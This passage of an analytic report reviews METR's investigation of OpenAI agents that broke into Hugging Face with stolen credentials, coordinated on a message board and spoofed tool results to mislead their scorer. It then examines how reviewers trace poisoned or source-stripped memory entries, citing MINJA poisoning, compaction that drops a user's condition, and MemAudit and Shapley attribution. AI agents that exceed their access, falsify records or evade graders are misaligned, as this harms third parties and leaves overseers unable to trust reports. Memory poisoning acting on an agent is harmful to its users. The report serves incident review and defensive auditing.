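*t₀* + (*k*/*n*) × (*t₁* − *t₀*).

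If an agent saw the time 10:00 and then, ten steps later, 10:20, METR would date the fifth step to 10:10. METR tested this method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

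METR's estimates fit OpenAI's table of events well. METR puts the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. METR puts the first command run on Hugging Face's systems at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. But both accounts come from OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had read METR's drafts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The accounts also differ on how many working credentials the agent found, with METR reporting two and OpenAI reporting 14.

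### AI agents did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. METR gave the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with records or trying to warn a human. For each kind, they listed relevant passages and rated their importance. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then reported what they found. The researchers checked what they could of the agents' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

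METR acknowledges that one agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

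The choice of reader is also a problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but says it might have missed a lie. A reviewer with more time could have had another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, which would at least have exposed errors specific to Sol.

### Some of the tool results were false

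Tool results are normally among the most reliable parts of a transcript because software records them. In this case, the agents learned to interfere with that software. They believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to falsify them. By 11 July they could appear to run one command while running another.

METR found false tool results in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases it found were small, easily recognised tests like this, and the steps an agent took to set up the deception remained visible in its transcript. But METR's first search for deception missed the practice entirely, and a later search missed some known cases. Its failure to find more serious falsification is therefore only moderate evidence that there was none.

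OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR, however, reports altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two may be describing different copies of the record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report explains the difference. An outside reviewer would want to compare a few of the 96 transcripts with whatever log OpenAI's monitors read.

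Both found no case in which an agent changed what the main transcript already contained. METR's finding covers only the period up to 13 July. Agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure between then and 19 July, and METR did not see transcripts from those days.

### How many took part, and what they wanted

The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board comes from the text search for the board's location, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The figure of about 700 agents in the attack is less direct because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. The category included supporting work such as searching for exposed credentials, so the figure is not a count of agents that got into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents may have joined only briefly. But the classification concerns actions, so a reviewer who doubted a particular case could look up the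 commands. The exact number may be off, but hundreds of agents almost certainly took part.

The agents' motive is harder to reconstruct. In July the usual explanation was that they wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. According to Dubach, a later edit, apparently to Hugging Face's account, replaced a statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

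The best evidence for METR's reading is that the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags. They withheld these flags because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Many also believed, often correctly, that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way. An answer key would be of little use to such an agent, while details of the scorer might help it fake a legitimate solution. OpenAI, which knew how it had set up the test, could tell METR that the scorer did not check how flags were obtained. A reviewer with only the agents' transcripts would have believed, as the agents did, that it did.

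METR also tried to measure motives by having an AI agent label the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Each agent could be given more than one motive. The labeler found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%.

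These numbers support a weaker claim than METR's headline. Nearly all the agents had both interests, and the two overlap, because records of earlier attempts could contain solutions as well as clues about scoring. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the labels depend on recorded reasoning, which is only partial evidence of why a model acted. The sample also leaves out the agents that began the search for credentials two days earlier. METR is probably right that the scorer mattered more than the July accounts suggested, but the 60 to 30 split is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

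Outside readers can check even less of this, since they don't have the transcripts. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its findings.

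Even so, METR got much less than it had asked for in its general proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. Under that proposal, according to The Decoder, investigators would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expected an investigation of that scope to take weeks or months.

### Two cases with a different division of records

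The UK AI Security Institute examined unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests. METR describes the institute's report as another case of agents improvising message boards, this time agents from a different company. Dubach notes that OpenAI called the institute's incident separate from the one at Hugging Face. The institute both ran and reviewed the tests. An evaluator in that position can record the commands and network traffic itself, so it can find out what the agents did without relying on the developer. It would still need the developer for anything about training, and for the model's full reasoning if the developer normally supplies only a summary.

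The operator of a public website is in a much weaker position. An AI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the report reached the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Without the developer, the portal's operator could have discovered the entry only if its server had logged the requests, the log still existed, and someone noticed that the requests were unusual. Even then, the log might show only an address and an account name. At Hugging Face, the agents had used other people's credentials and sent some traffic through outside services, so such a log could easily have pointed to the wrong party. Hugging Face also had thousands of events to work from and a developer investigating at the same time. An operator with a few odd requests from June would probably need the developer's transcripts to learn that an AI agent had made them.

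## Can a reviewer work out where a stored memory came from?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had the agents' transcripts, and METR traced nearly every message on the board to the agent that had posted it. A reviewer of an agent's memory may have far less. In the hardest case, the reviewer has only an entry such as "Supplier invoices go to account 4471", with no author, date or session attached.

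### What the text alone can establish

The accounts assistant's consolidation step could have produced this sentence from the manager's instruction or from the stranger's email. Mathematicians call a mapping like this, in which different inputs give the same output, many-to-one. Write *C* for the consolidation step, *h*₁ for the manager's history, *h*₂ for the email history and *m* for the entry:

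*C*(*h*₁) = *C*(*h*₂) = *m*.

A reviewer can run a keyword search on the entry, analyse its style or ask a language model about it. Each of these tests has only *m* as its input, and *m* is the same in both histories, so the test must give the same result for both. This is also true of any more sophisticated test that uses only *m*.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two histories that leave the same memory entry, "The user lives in Seattle". The user says where she lives in one history, and a third party reports it in the other. The paper then tested seven language models with flat entries of this kind and a task that called for acting on the stored fact. Nothing in the entries showed whether the user had stated the fact herself. The models took the action in 49.4% of the cases where she had, and in 50.3% of the cases where she hadn't and the action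 was not allowed.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this for software that checks memory entries. If two entries differ only in a detail that is missing from the checker's input, every checker gives them the same score. The result does not apply if the checker can see the original record.

In practice a language model words its entries a little differently each time, and the wording may depend on the source. The entry then carries some information about where it came from, but the data-processing inequality limits how much. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses this inequality to show that a compressed memory can't contain more about the answers to future questions than the original text did. The same reasoning applies to sources. Let *S* be the source, *X* the full history and *M* an entry made from that history alone. Then

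*I*(*S*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting the history can preserve information about the source or lose it, but can't add any. A test on the entry is a further step of processing, so the same limit applies to its result. Only evidence that didn't pass through the entry, such as a transcript or a log, can tell the reviewer more.

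The wording of an entry may reveal little about its source, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, for assistants like this one, 90% of payment entries come from the user, 8% from tool output and 2% from outside email, and that each source had the same chance, say 0.3, of producing the exact sentence in the store. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by that chance, which gives 0.27, 0.024 and 0.006, and then divides each product by their total, 0.3. The results are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same probabilities the reviewer had before reading the entry.

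Now suppose the entry contains a stiff, formal phrase that is three times as likely if the source was an outside email.

| Source | Before reading the entry | Chance of this wording | Product | After reading the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.865 |
| Tool | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| Outside email | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.058 |

The probability that the email is the source has risen from 2% to about 6%, but the user is still fifteen times as likely. For the email to be as likely as the other two sources together, the phrase would have to be 49 times as likely under the email as under the other two, since 0.98 divided by 0.02 is 49. The reviewer starts with about 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the source, and checking for the phrase removes about 0.01 bits on average (the mutual information).

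The starting probabilities matter more than the clue here, and they are open to dispute. The reviewer is looking at an entry that led to a payment to the wrong account, and such entries may come from outsiders much more often than a random entry would. If the starting probability for the email were 0.30, the same phrase would raise it to about 0.56. The entry doesn't show which starting probability is right, so a reviewer who estimates how likely an origin is should also state the starting probability they assumed.

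### How consolidation removes the clues

A reviewer would like a memory entry to name its source, as in "according to an email from a supplier". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that the grammar of many languages requires speakers to indicate whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. English has no such rule, so a language model that rewrites an English conversation can drop the source and still produce a normal sentence.

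In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether three memory stores kept any sign that an offhand remark had come from a person. Two of them, Mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract facts. The third, a control, saved each message word for word with a label for its speaker. Kwon planted a short note claiming that a fictional employee, Alice, had just become an "admin" with wide access to company systems. After each of ten trials per store, a script checked whether the stored entry still showed that somebody had said this. Mem0 and LangMem stored the remark as a flat fact in every trial, and the control never did.

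In another test, someone mentioned during a casual conversation about a broken coffee machine that Alice "made admin last Friday." Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The model had inferred the date from "last Friday", but a reviewer could easily mistake the entry for a personnel record.

Kwon's ten trials are good evidence that consolidation drops the record of who spoke, but weak evidence that it drops doubt. Kwon calls the planted remarks hedged, but they are mostly just casual. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" expresses no doubt that a store could remove. The script counted an entry as flat if it mentioned the admin role without a word such as "said" or "noted", and the control store passed automatically because it put "user:" before every message.

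Kwon tested Zep, which organises memories as a network of dated facts, on remarks with real hedges about twelve invented people. When a remark said that a person was "probably" an admin, Zep never stored this as a flat fact. But it dropped the attribution from all twelve attributed claims and turned eleven of twelve rumours into plain statements. Zep also keeps the original messages, so a reviewer of a Zep store could check the rewritten facts against them.

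Whether the attribution survives also depends on which model does the rewriting. Kwon ran Mem0 with four models and gave each the remark in five phrasings. GPT-4o mini kept the attribution in three, while the other models kept it in one at most. Two companies using the same memory product with different models could therefore leave a reviewer with quite different clues.

### Who said it matters less to the agent than how

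Kwon's other experiments count against inferring that, because the agent paid an account, the entry probably came from someone with authority rather than a stranger. These experiments skip the memory store and put a false claim about Alice directly into the prompt of an agent that grants or denies access. Alice is actually a "viewer", the lowest level of access.

When the claim read "Alice's clearance is admin", each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, all that the claim would have justified if true. Attributing the claim to a user lowered the figure to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but barely changed it for the others. Attributing it to a made-up "system of record" changed nothing. Hedging the claim as "Alice is probably an admin" reduced wrong approvals to zero for the two Anthropic models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. But another hedge, "Alice is reportedly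 an admin", led to as many wrong approvals as the flat claim for four of the five models.

These test sets are small and artificial. The main comparison used 12 constructed scenarios with six requests each, and Kwon says the rates are exact for those scenarios, not estimates for agents in general. Three of the five models also date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect with newer models. Naming the source in the entry lowered the rate of unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 40.5%, which is still high. The fact that an agent acted on an entry is therefore poor evidence that the entry had a trustworthy source.

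A false entry isn't good evidence of an attack either. Kwon built sessions in which Alice had really been an admin and then lost the role in a conversation that never reached the store. Mem0 and LangMem kept the old statement as a current fact in all four of these sessions. When the correction came up in the same session, both products recorded it.

Kwon also tried telling the extraction model to keep any hedge or attribution in the stored sentence. Wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the store still recorded the claim in all five cases. The instruction makes entries more useful to a reviewer and safer for the agent, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can write a confident sentence to begin with.

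### How often entries lose their source

Zhan and colleagues measured the loss on a larger scale. Their benchmark puts each of 350 claims in two histories, one in which the user states the claim and one in which it comes only from a source that can't speak for her, such as a tool result, an outside document or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real products, with each of seven current models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one claim as though its source had more authority than it did. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the claims that the user hadn't made.

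On average, the writers gave 17.8% of these claims too much authority, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and left out the other 74.0%. The 17.8% is hard to compare with Kwon's 100%, because the first of Kwon's planted notes was expressly "for the records", while the writers in the benchmark were free to ignore a claim and usually did. Of the claims they did store, about two-thirds ended up with too much authority, which is the more relevant figure for a reviewer, who sees only what the agent stored. Other tests give higher rates. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.958 to 1.000 for a similar measure.

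The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how strongly an entry's existence suggests that the user made the claim. The models writing the memories stored 61.5% of the claims the user had made. When she hadn't made the claim, they stored it with too much authority 17.8% of the time. If the two kinds of history were equally common, an entry that reads like the user's own statement would be about three and a half times as likely to have come from her as from another source. The ratio is about ten for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reviewer who knows which model wrote the entry can use these figures to set a starting probability, but they are averages and can't establish where a particular entry came from.

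Later rewriting adds errors. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rounds of consolidation and checked whether the entries still described the timing and certainty of events correctly. When Gemma 4 wrote the entries, 8.4% had the wrong timing after the first extraction and 69.7% did by the fourth round. Errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or already done rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, a reviewer who finds an old entry that has been merged many times shouldn't put much weight on its tense or dates.

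### Compaction loses sources within a session

Agents also lose track of sources mid-task, when compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine step that agents now take well before their context window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in the rest of the session. The omitted material therefore can't shape any memory entry the agent later writes from that context.

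According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), prose summaries merge earlier work into a narrative that loses the record of where it came from, and nobody can detect errors in the summaries from the compacted text alone. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that the summary format in coding agents has no field for origin, but tools that store each message's role as separate data did not lose the origin in the tests.

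A summary can mislead a reviewer about what the user asked for. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an email agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a scripted message prompted it to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a reviewer who had only that summary would think the user had ordered the deletions.

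In the same team's wider tests, the compactors kept only 17% of such conditions on average. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) takes this and other results as a sign that the damage comes from rewriting the text rather than from shortening it. But one method in the tests kept the five most recent turns unchanged and dropped everything earlier, and it lost almost every condition the researchers had inserted. Rewriting adds the problem that the remaining text can look complete.

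Operators who only check whether an agent finishes its task may not notice the information lost in compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, for two models with million-token windows, task performance hardly changed with the context length at which compaction began.

If the full transcript survives, the reviewer can read messages that the agent could no longer see after compaction. But an entry the agent wrote after compaction may have come directly from the summary. To find the original message, the reviewer has to trace the entry to a line in the summary, then trace that line to the conversation. Both steps have the same many-to-one problem.

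### What a search of the history can recover

If the history survives, a reviewer can search it for passages that justify an entry. Liu and Zhao tested how well this works in an audit they call DerivAudit. They took 400 unedited memory entries that two systems had written from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. The system that wrote each entry had also cited passages as its sources.

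Liu and Zhao had each entry judged twice, once using only the cited passages and once adding up to 12 passages that a keyword search had found elsewhere in the history, with a limit of 16 in all. The search covered only what came before the system wrote the entry. They didn't count older memory entries as independent evidence, since an entry made from a conversation can't confirm what happened in it.

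An entry *m* passed only if the evidence *E* supported every member of *O*(*m*), the set of parts that make up the entry's meaning. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move.

The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem entries. For about 60% of these, the wider search found support in the conversation that the writing system had failed to cite. A poor citation therefore doesn't show that the model made the entry up.

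After the wider search, between 17% and 21% of the entries still lacked support. In many of the published examples, the entry distorts something a person actually said. One speaker hoped to set up a sports academy, but the entry described her as "actively building" it. Another, Tim, was learning the violin and, according to a different exchange, had played the piano for about four months. The entry stated that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The cited passages seemed to support this, and the mistake became clear only from the wider history. If the accounts assistant merged the manager's two remarks about invoices and account 4471, it made the same kind of error.

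The search covers at most 16 passages, which are a small part of a long history. When it reached that cap without finding support, Liu and Zhao marked the case as unresolved instead of unsupported. A reviewer of a real incident should likewise report that a search of certain records found no source, which is a weaker finding than that no source exists.

### The distributed-evidence paradox

More evidence can also make a false entry look true. Of the 107 LoCoMo entries that their citations supported, 25 needed more than one passage. A checker that doesn't combine passages will reject entries like these, but one that combines them readily may accept a connection that nobody made, as long as each piece appears somewhere in the history. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

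The test used 70 sets of matched examples, each with a valid and an invalid entry, and with the evidence either close together or spread across the conversation. When the evidence was spread out, the model Qwen3-30B caught only 8.6% of the invalid entries, and only 11.4% when given a list of the parts to check.

Spreading out the evidence also adds text to read, which could have explained the poor result. To test this, Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length in the same positions. Depending on the checking method, Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of the invalid entries with the plausible passages and 0% to 10% with the irrelevant ones, so it was misled by the plausible content rather than the amount of text.

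Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which of the 400 real entries a memory store should accept. Of the 391 entries with a settled label, 78 either had no support in the history or contradicted it. The table shows the share of those 78 that each model accepted.

| Checking model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history and a list of parts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
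| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

All three models accepted most of the bad entries under every condition. With only 78 entries, the smaller differences between columns could be due to chance. The wider history clearly helped with good entries that had poor citations, raising Gemma's acceptance of them from 58.0% to 95.5%, but it also made Gemma and Llama accept more of the bad entries.

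When Liu and Zhao added four more statements, all known to be true, to the checklist for each valid entry, Gemma's acceptance of those entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed. A reviewer who uses a model to check memory entries could therefore get opposite results from the same evidence by changing the length of the checklist. It would be sensible to test the checklist first on entries whose status is already certain.

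The reference labels in the study also came mostly from models. Two model instances labelled each entry separately, and where they disagreed, a third chose the label without being shown which instance had given which answer. People reviewed a sample and agreed with 96.0% of the labels. That is reassuring, but the labelling models may still have accepted plausible combinations too often, as the checking models did, in which case the true share of unsupported entries would be higher than 17 to 21%. The three checking models are mid-sized and openly available, and the strongest current models might do better.

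### Support for an entry does not show its origin

DerivAudit tests whether a history justifies an entry. It isn't meant to identify which passage the writer used, and its results can't be used to do so.

In one of the study's controls, Liu and Zhao took examples in which the history supported an entry more than once and removed the redundant evidence, leaving at least one sufficient set of passages. The checker never changed its verdict from supported to unsupported, which is how a test of support ought to behave. But if the manager's message and the stranger's email both contain the instruction about account 4471, a reviewer could delete either one from the history and the entry would still pass, so the reviewer can't tell from the verdict which one the agent used.

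Dates help only if they rule out one of the two possible sources. If the manager wrote on 5 August, the email arrived on 8 August and the agent saved the entry on 11 August, the entry could have come from either.

A wider search can make a memory's origin harder to determine, because it also returns passages that the system didn't receive when it wrote the entry. A reviewer can narrow the candidates by working out what the consolidation step received as input. Mem0's extraction step, for example, receives only recent messages and a running summary. If a reviewer can rebuild that input, they can rule out an instruction from three weeks earlier as the direct source, though it could still have reached the entry through the summary.

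If the language model chooses the citations, a reviewer can't rely on them to show where an entry came from, since the model can cite a passage that fits the entry but that it didn't use. Even an accurate record of the source doesn't show that the source supports the entry. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarising system that guarantees a link from every sentence to a passage in the source documents, but it warns that the passage may not support the sentence.

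In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues therefore focus on preserving the link between an entry and the evidence that produced it. They want memory systems to distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) bases a similar design on research into source monitoring, people's ability to tell what they observed from what they inferred or imagined. Every claim in its store must point to at least one original passage. A reviewer can start with that passage, but even if it supports the claim, the pointer doesn't prove that the claim came from it.

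### When the origin can be settled

A reviewer can sometimes work out where a stored entry came from by finding a message that supports it and ruling out every other source. With the full history and every speaker's role available, Zhan and colleagues had a model find the message that best supported each of 4,453 stored entries. They then labelled each entry by who wrote that message, and 98.7% of the labels matched the reference labels.

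This was a search for messages that supported a claim. It also worked as a test of where the claim came from because the researchers had built most of the test claims to come from a single source, so for those claims the supporting message was the only one that could have produced them. In real histories, people repeat themselves, forward emails and quote documents, so a message can support a claim without being its source.

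The argument from a single source also requires a complete history. The first transcripts that METR received from OpenAI turned out to cover roughly 30% of the agents' activity. With gaps like that, an entry may have had other sources that the reviewer can't see. If the manager's message is the only mention of account 4471 in the surviving transcripts, but a week of August is missing, the email could have arrived that week.

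A distinctive string is often better evidence. Suppose the email gave the account as "4471-K", the manager always wrote "4471", and the stored entry contains "4471-K". Suppose also that an entry made from the email has a 0.5 chance of keeping the suffix, and an entry from another source has a 0.0001 chance of containing it by accident. With the earlier starting probabilities, the probability that the entry came from the email rises from 2% to about 99%. A company can create such strings deliberately by putting hidden marks in its documents. The string has to survive consolidation, and the reviewer has to check that it appears nowhere else. If the manager had forwarded the email, for example, her message would also contain the suffix.

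A mistake can help identify a memory's source, just as a distinctive string can. One entry says that Tim had played the violin for four months, which nobody in the conversation said. The entry makes sense only if the writer had both the remark about the violin and the one about the piano. An unsupported entry can therefore be easier to trace than a correct one, which anyone who knew the truth could have written. The reviewer still has to consider whether the model invented the detail or took it from a source that no longer exists.

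A reviewer with a working copy of the memory software can also rerun the consolidation step on altered histories. Suppose the entry about account 4471 appears in 70 of 100 runs without the email, and in 5 of 100 runs without the manager's message. The manager's message alone would then be about fourteen times as likely to produce the entry as the email alone. This suggests that she was the source, provided that the model and its instructions haven't changed since August. But the original run included both messages, and the model may have drawn on both.

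## Can a reviewer show which memory caused an action?

A reviewer who can't find out where the entry about account 4471 came from can still test its effect by replaying the October session without it. But a single replay can easily mislead, because another entry may have the same effect and the assistant may behave differently from run to run.

### Why logs and transcripts are not enough

If an agent retrieves the same number of memory entries for every query, which is the usual design, a reviewer can't determine what an entry contributed by checking the retrieval log to see whether things went wrong more often when the agent retrieved it. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves this. Suppose an agent has four entries, always retrieves two of them, and succeeds 70% of the time whichever two it gets. The entries might add nothing, with the agent succeeding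 70% of the time even without memory. Or the agent might succeed only 10% of the time without memory, with each retrieved entry adding 30 percentage points. Both explanations fit the log, however long it gets. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and could not determine any entry's contribution in any of them.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labelling a finished transcript can't separate cause from coincidence. Language models are also poor at this labelling. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% at identifying the step that caused a failure, on a 2025 benchmark. Newer models may do better, but their labels would still be guesses about what would have happened if that step had been different.

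### Scoring an entry by removing it

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, turn the removal test into a score. Let *q* be the query that led to the harm, *y* the agent's output at the time, and *y*′ its output when it runs again on the same query with entry *m* removed from the store. A function *h* measures how harmful an output is. Then

influence(*m*) = *h*(*q*, *y*) − *h*(*q*, *y*′).

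In the experiments, *h* is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the assistant pays account 4471 when the entry is in memory and the correct account when it isn't, the entry scores 1 − 0 = 1. If it pays 4471 both times, the entry scores 0. When there are several harmful events, the method adds up each entry's scores across them.

The second signal doesn't involve replay. A small language model compares each entry with entries on similar subjects and estimates how strongly they contradict each other. Each contradiction counts for more if the two entries are closely related:

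anomaly(*m*) = Σ *w*(*m*, *n*) × sim(*m*, *n*),

where the sum runs over the neighbouring entries *n*, *w* is the strength of the contradiction and sim is the similarity in meaning. The idea is that a planted entry will often clash with what the agent has already stored. After putting both signals on a common scale, the method ranks the entries by

0.6 × influence + 0.4 × anomaly

and removes those at the top.

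This combined score is useful for cleaning up a memory store, but a reviewer shouldn't report it as a measure of influence. An entry with no influence and the highest anomaly score gets 0.40. An entry with an influence of 0.5 and an anomaly score of 0.2 gets only 0.38, though only the second entry affected the outcome. A reviewer explaining a particular payment should report the influence and anomaly scores separately.

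### How well this worked

Tan and colleagues tested the method against MINJA, an attack in which someone plants entries in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation, without access to its database. In the question-answering test, the planted entries taught the agent to shift its multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping test, they steered an agent shopping for a toothbrush on a simulated website toward a particular DenTek product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought that product. Planted entries made up 20% of the memory store in the question-answering test and 15% in the shopping test.

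For comparison, the researchers deleted the same number of entries at random, deleted those the agent retrieved most often, and deleted those that most contradicted their neighbours. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after each kind of deletion.

| Task and model | Before | Random | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
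| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.0% |

The ranking outperforms the simpler methods by enough that it must be picking out many of the right entries. The 0% attack success rates are probably too optimistic, though. The researchers chose the weight of 0.6 because it did best of the four they tried on the same tasks. With weights of 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time. The paper also reports two different results for DeepSeek on questions with the same share of planted entries, 10% in the main results and 0% in a later table. It gives no error bars, and the researchers have not released their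 code.

Replay alone was much less effective than the combination. When the researchers ranked entries only by influence, the attack on GPT-4o still succeeded on 32.0% of the questions and in 48.3% of the shopping sessions.

The method became much less effective when planted entries were more common. When they made up 25% of the store, the attack on the question-answering agents succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up, and at 50% it succeeded at least 90% of the time. For the shopping agents, the success rate after the clean-up went from zero to at least 80% when the planted share rose from 15% to 24%. Once there are enough planted entries, they are consistent with each other and no longer look anomalous, and removing one leaves others that have the same effect. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases.

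GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the DeepSeek model all date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could steer a current agent. But the difficulty of identifying which memory caused an action when several entries have the same effect is a logical one, and later studies with newer models also found it.

### When either of two entries is enough

Suppose the store contains both "Supplier invoices go to account 4471" and "Use account 4471 for supplier payments", and either entry alone is enough to make the assistant pay the wrong account. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who tests one entry at a time would clear both, although removing them together would have prevented the error.

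In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove this in general and propose using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. An entry's Shapley value is how much the harm rises, on average over all possible orders, when that entry is added to the context window. In half of the orders, the first entry goes in before the second and raises the harm from 0 to 1. In the other half, the harm is already 1, so the first entry adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore ½, and so is the second entry's.

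The opposite mistake occurs when the harm requires two entries together. Removing either one prevents the harm, so each scores 1, and the reviewer would seem to find two complete causes of a single payment. The Shapley value again gives each entry ½. Shah tested this on a made-up three-step process that failed only when two particular steps went wrong. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third roughly zero, close to the correct answer.

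Yang and colleagues ran their comparison with Kimi-k2.6, a much newer model than those in the MemAudit study. They planted false entries in long conversations and checked that each set caused wrong answers. In the 285 cases with two interchangeable false entries, removing one entry at a time found 12.3% of the false entries, and the Shapley method found 83.2%. But the Shapley method identified exactly the right set in only 49.1% of those cases. A reviewer could use it to narrow the search but would need to confirm that any particular entry caused the wrong answer.

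The Shapley value takes a lot of computation. Five retrieved entries can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and twenty in more than a million, so researchers test a sample of the possible orders. Removing every entry that mentions account 4471 is often a more practical first step. If the payment then goes elsewhere, the reviewer can restore the entries one at a time to see which ones bring the problem back.

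If the payment still goes to 4471, the number may have reached the assistant outside its memory. It may have been printed on the invoice, or the assistant may have mentioned it to the manager in September and she may have repeated it in her next request. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured the second route in 144 constructed conversations by planting an error in an assistant's reply. Correcting the memory afterwards removed 70.2% of the error's remaining effect, correcting the user's follow-up questions removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger ones. A reviewer should still search both the messages and the memory store before concluding that the memory didn't matter.

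### When the action recurs in seven of ten replays

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent can do different things with the same input. Suppose the reviewer replays the October session ten times without changing anything, and the assistant pays account 4471 in seven of them. The best estimate of how often it does this is 0.7, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14.

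The true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 89% (a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples and which Shah also uses).

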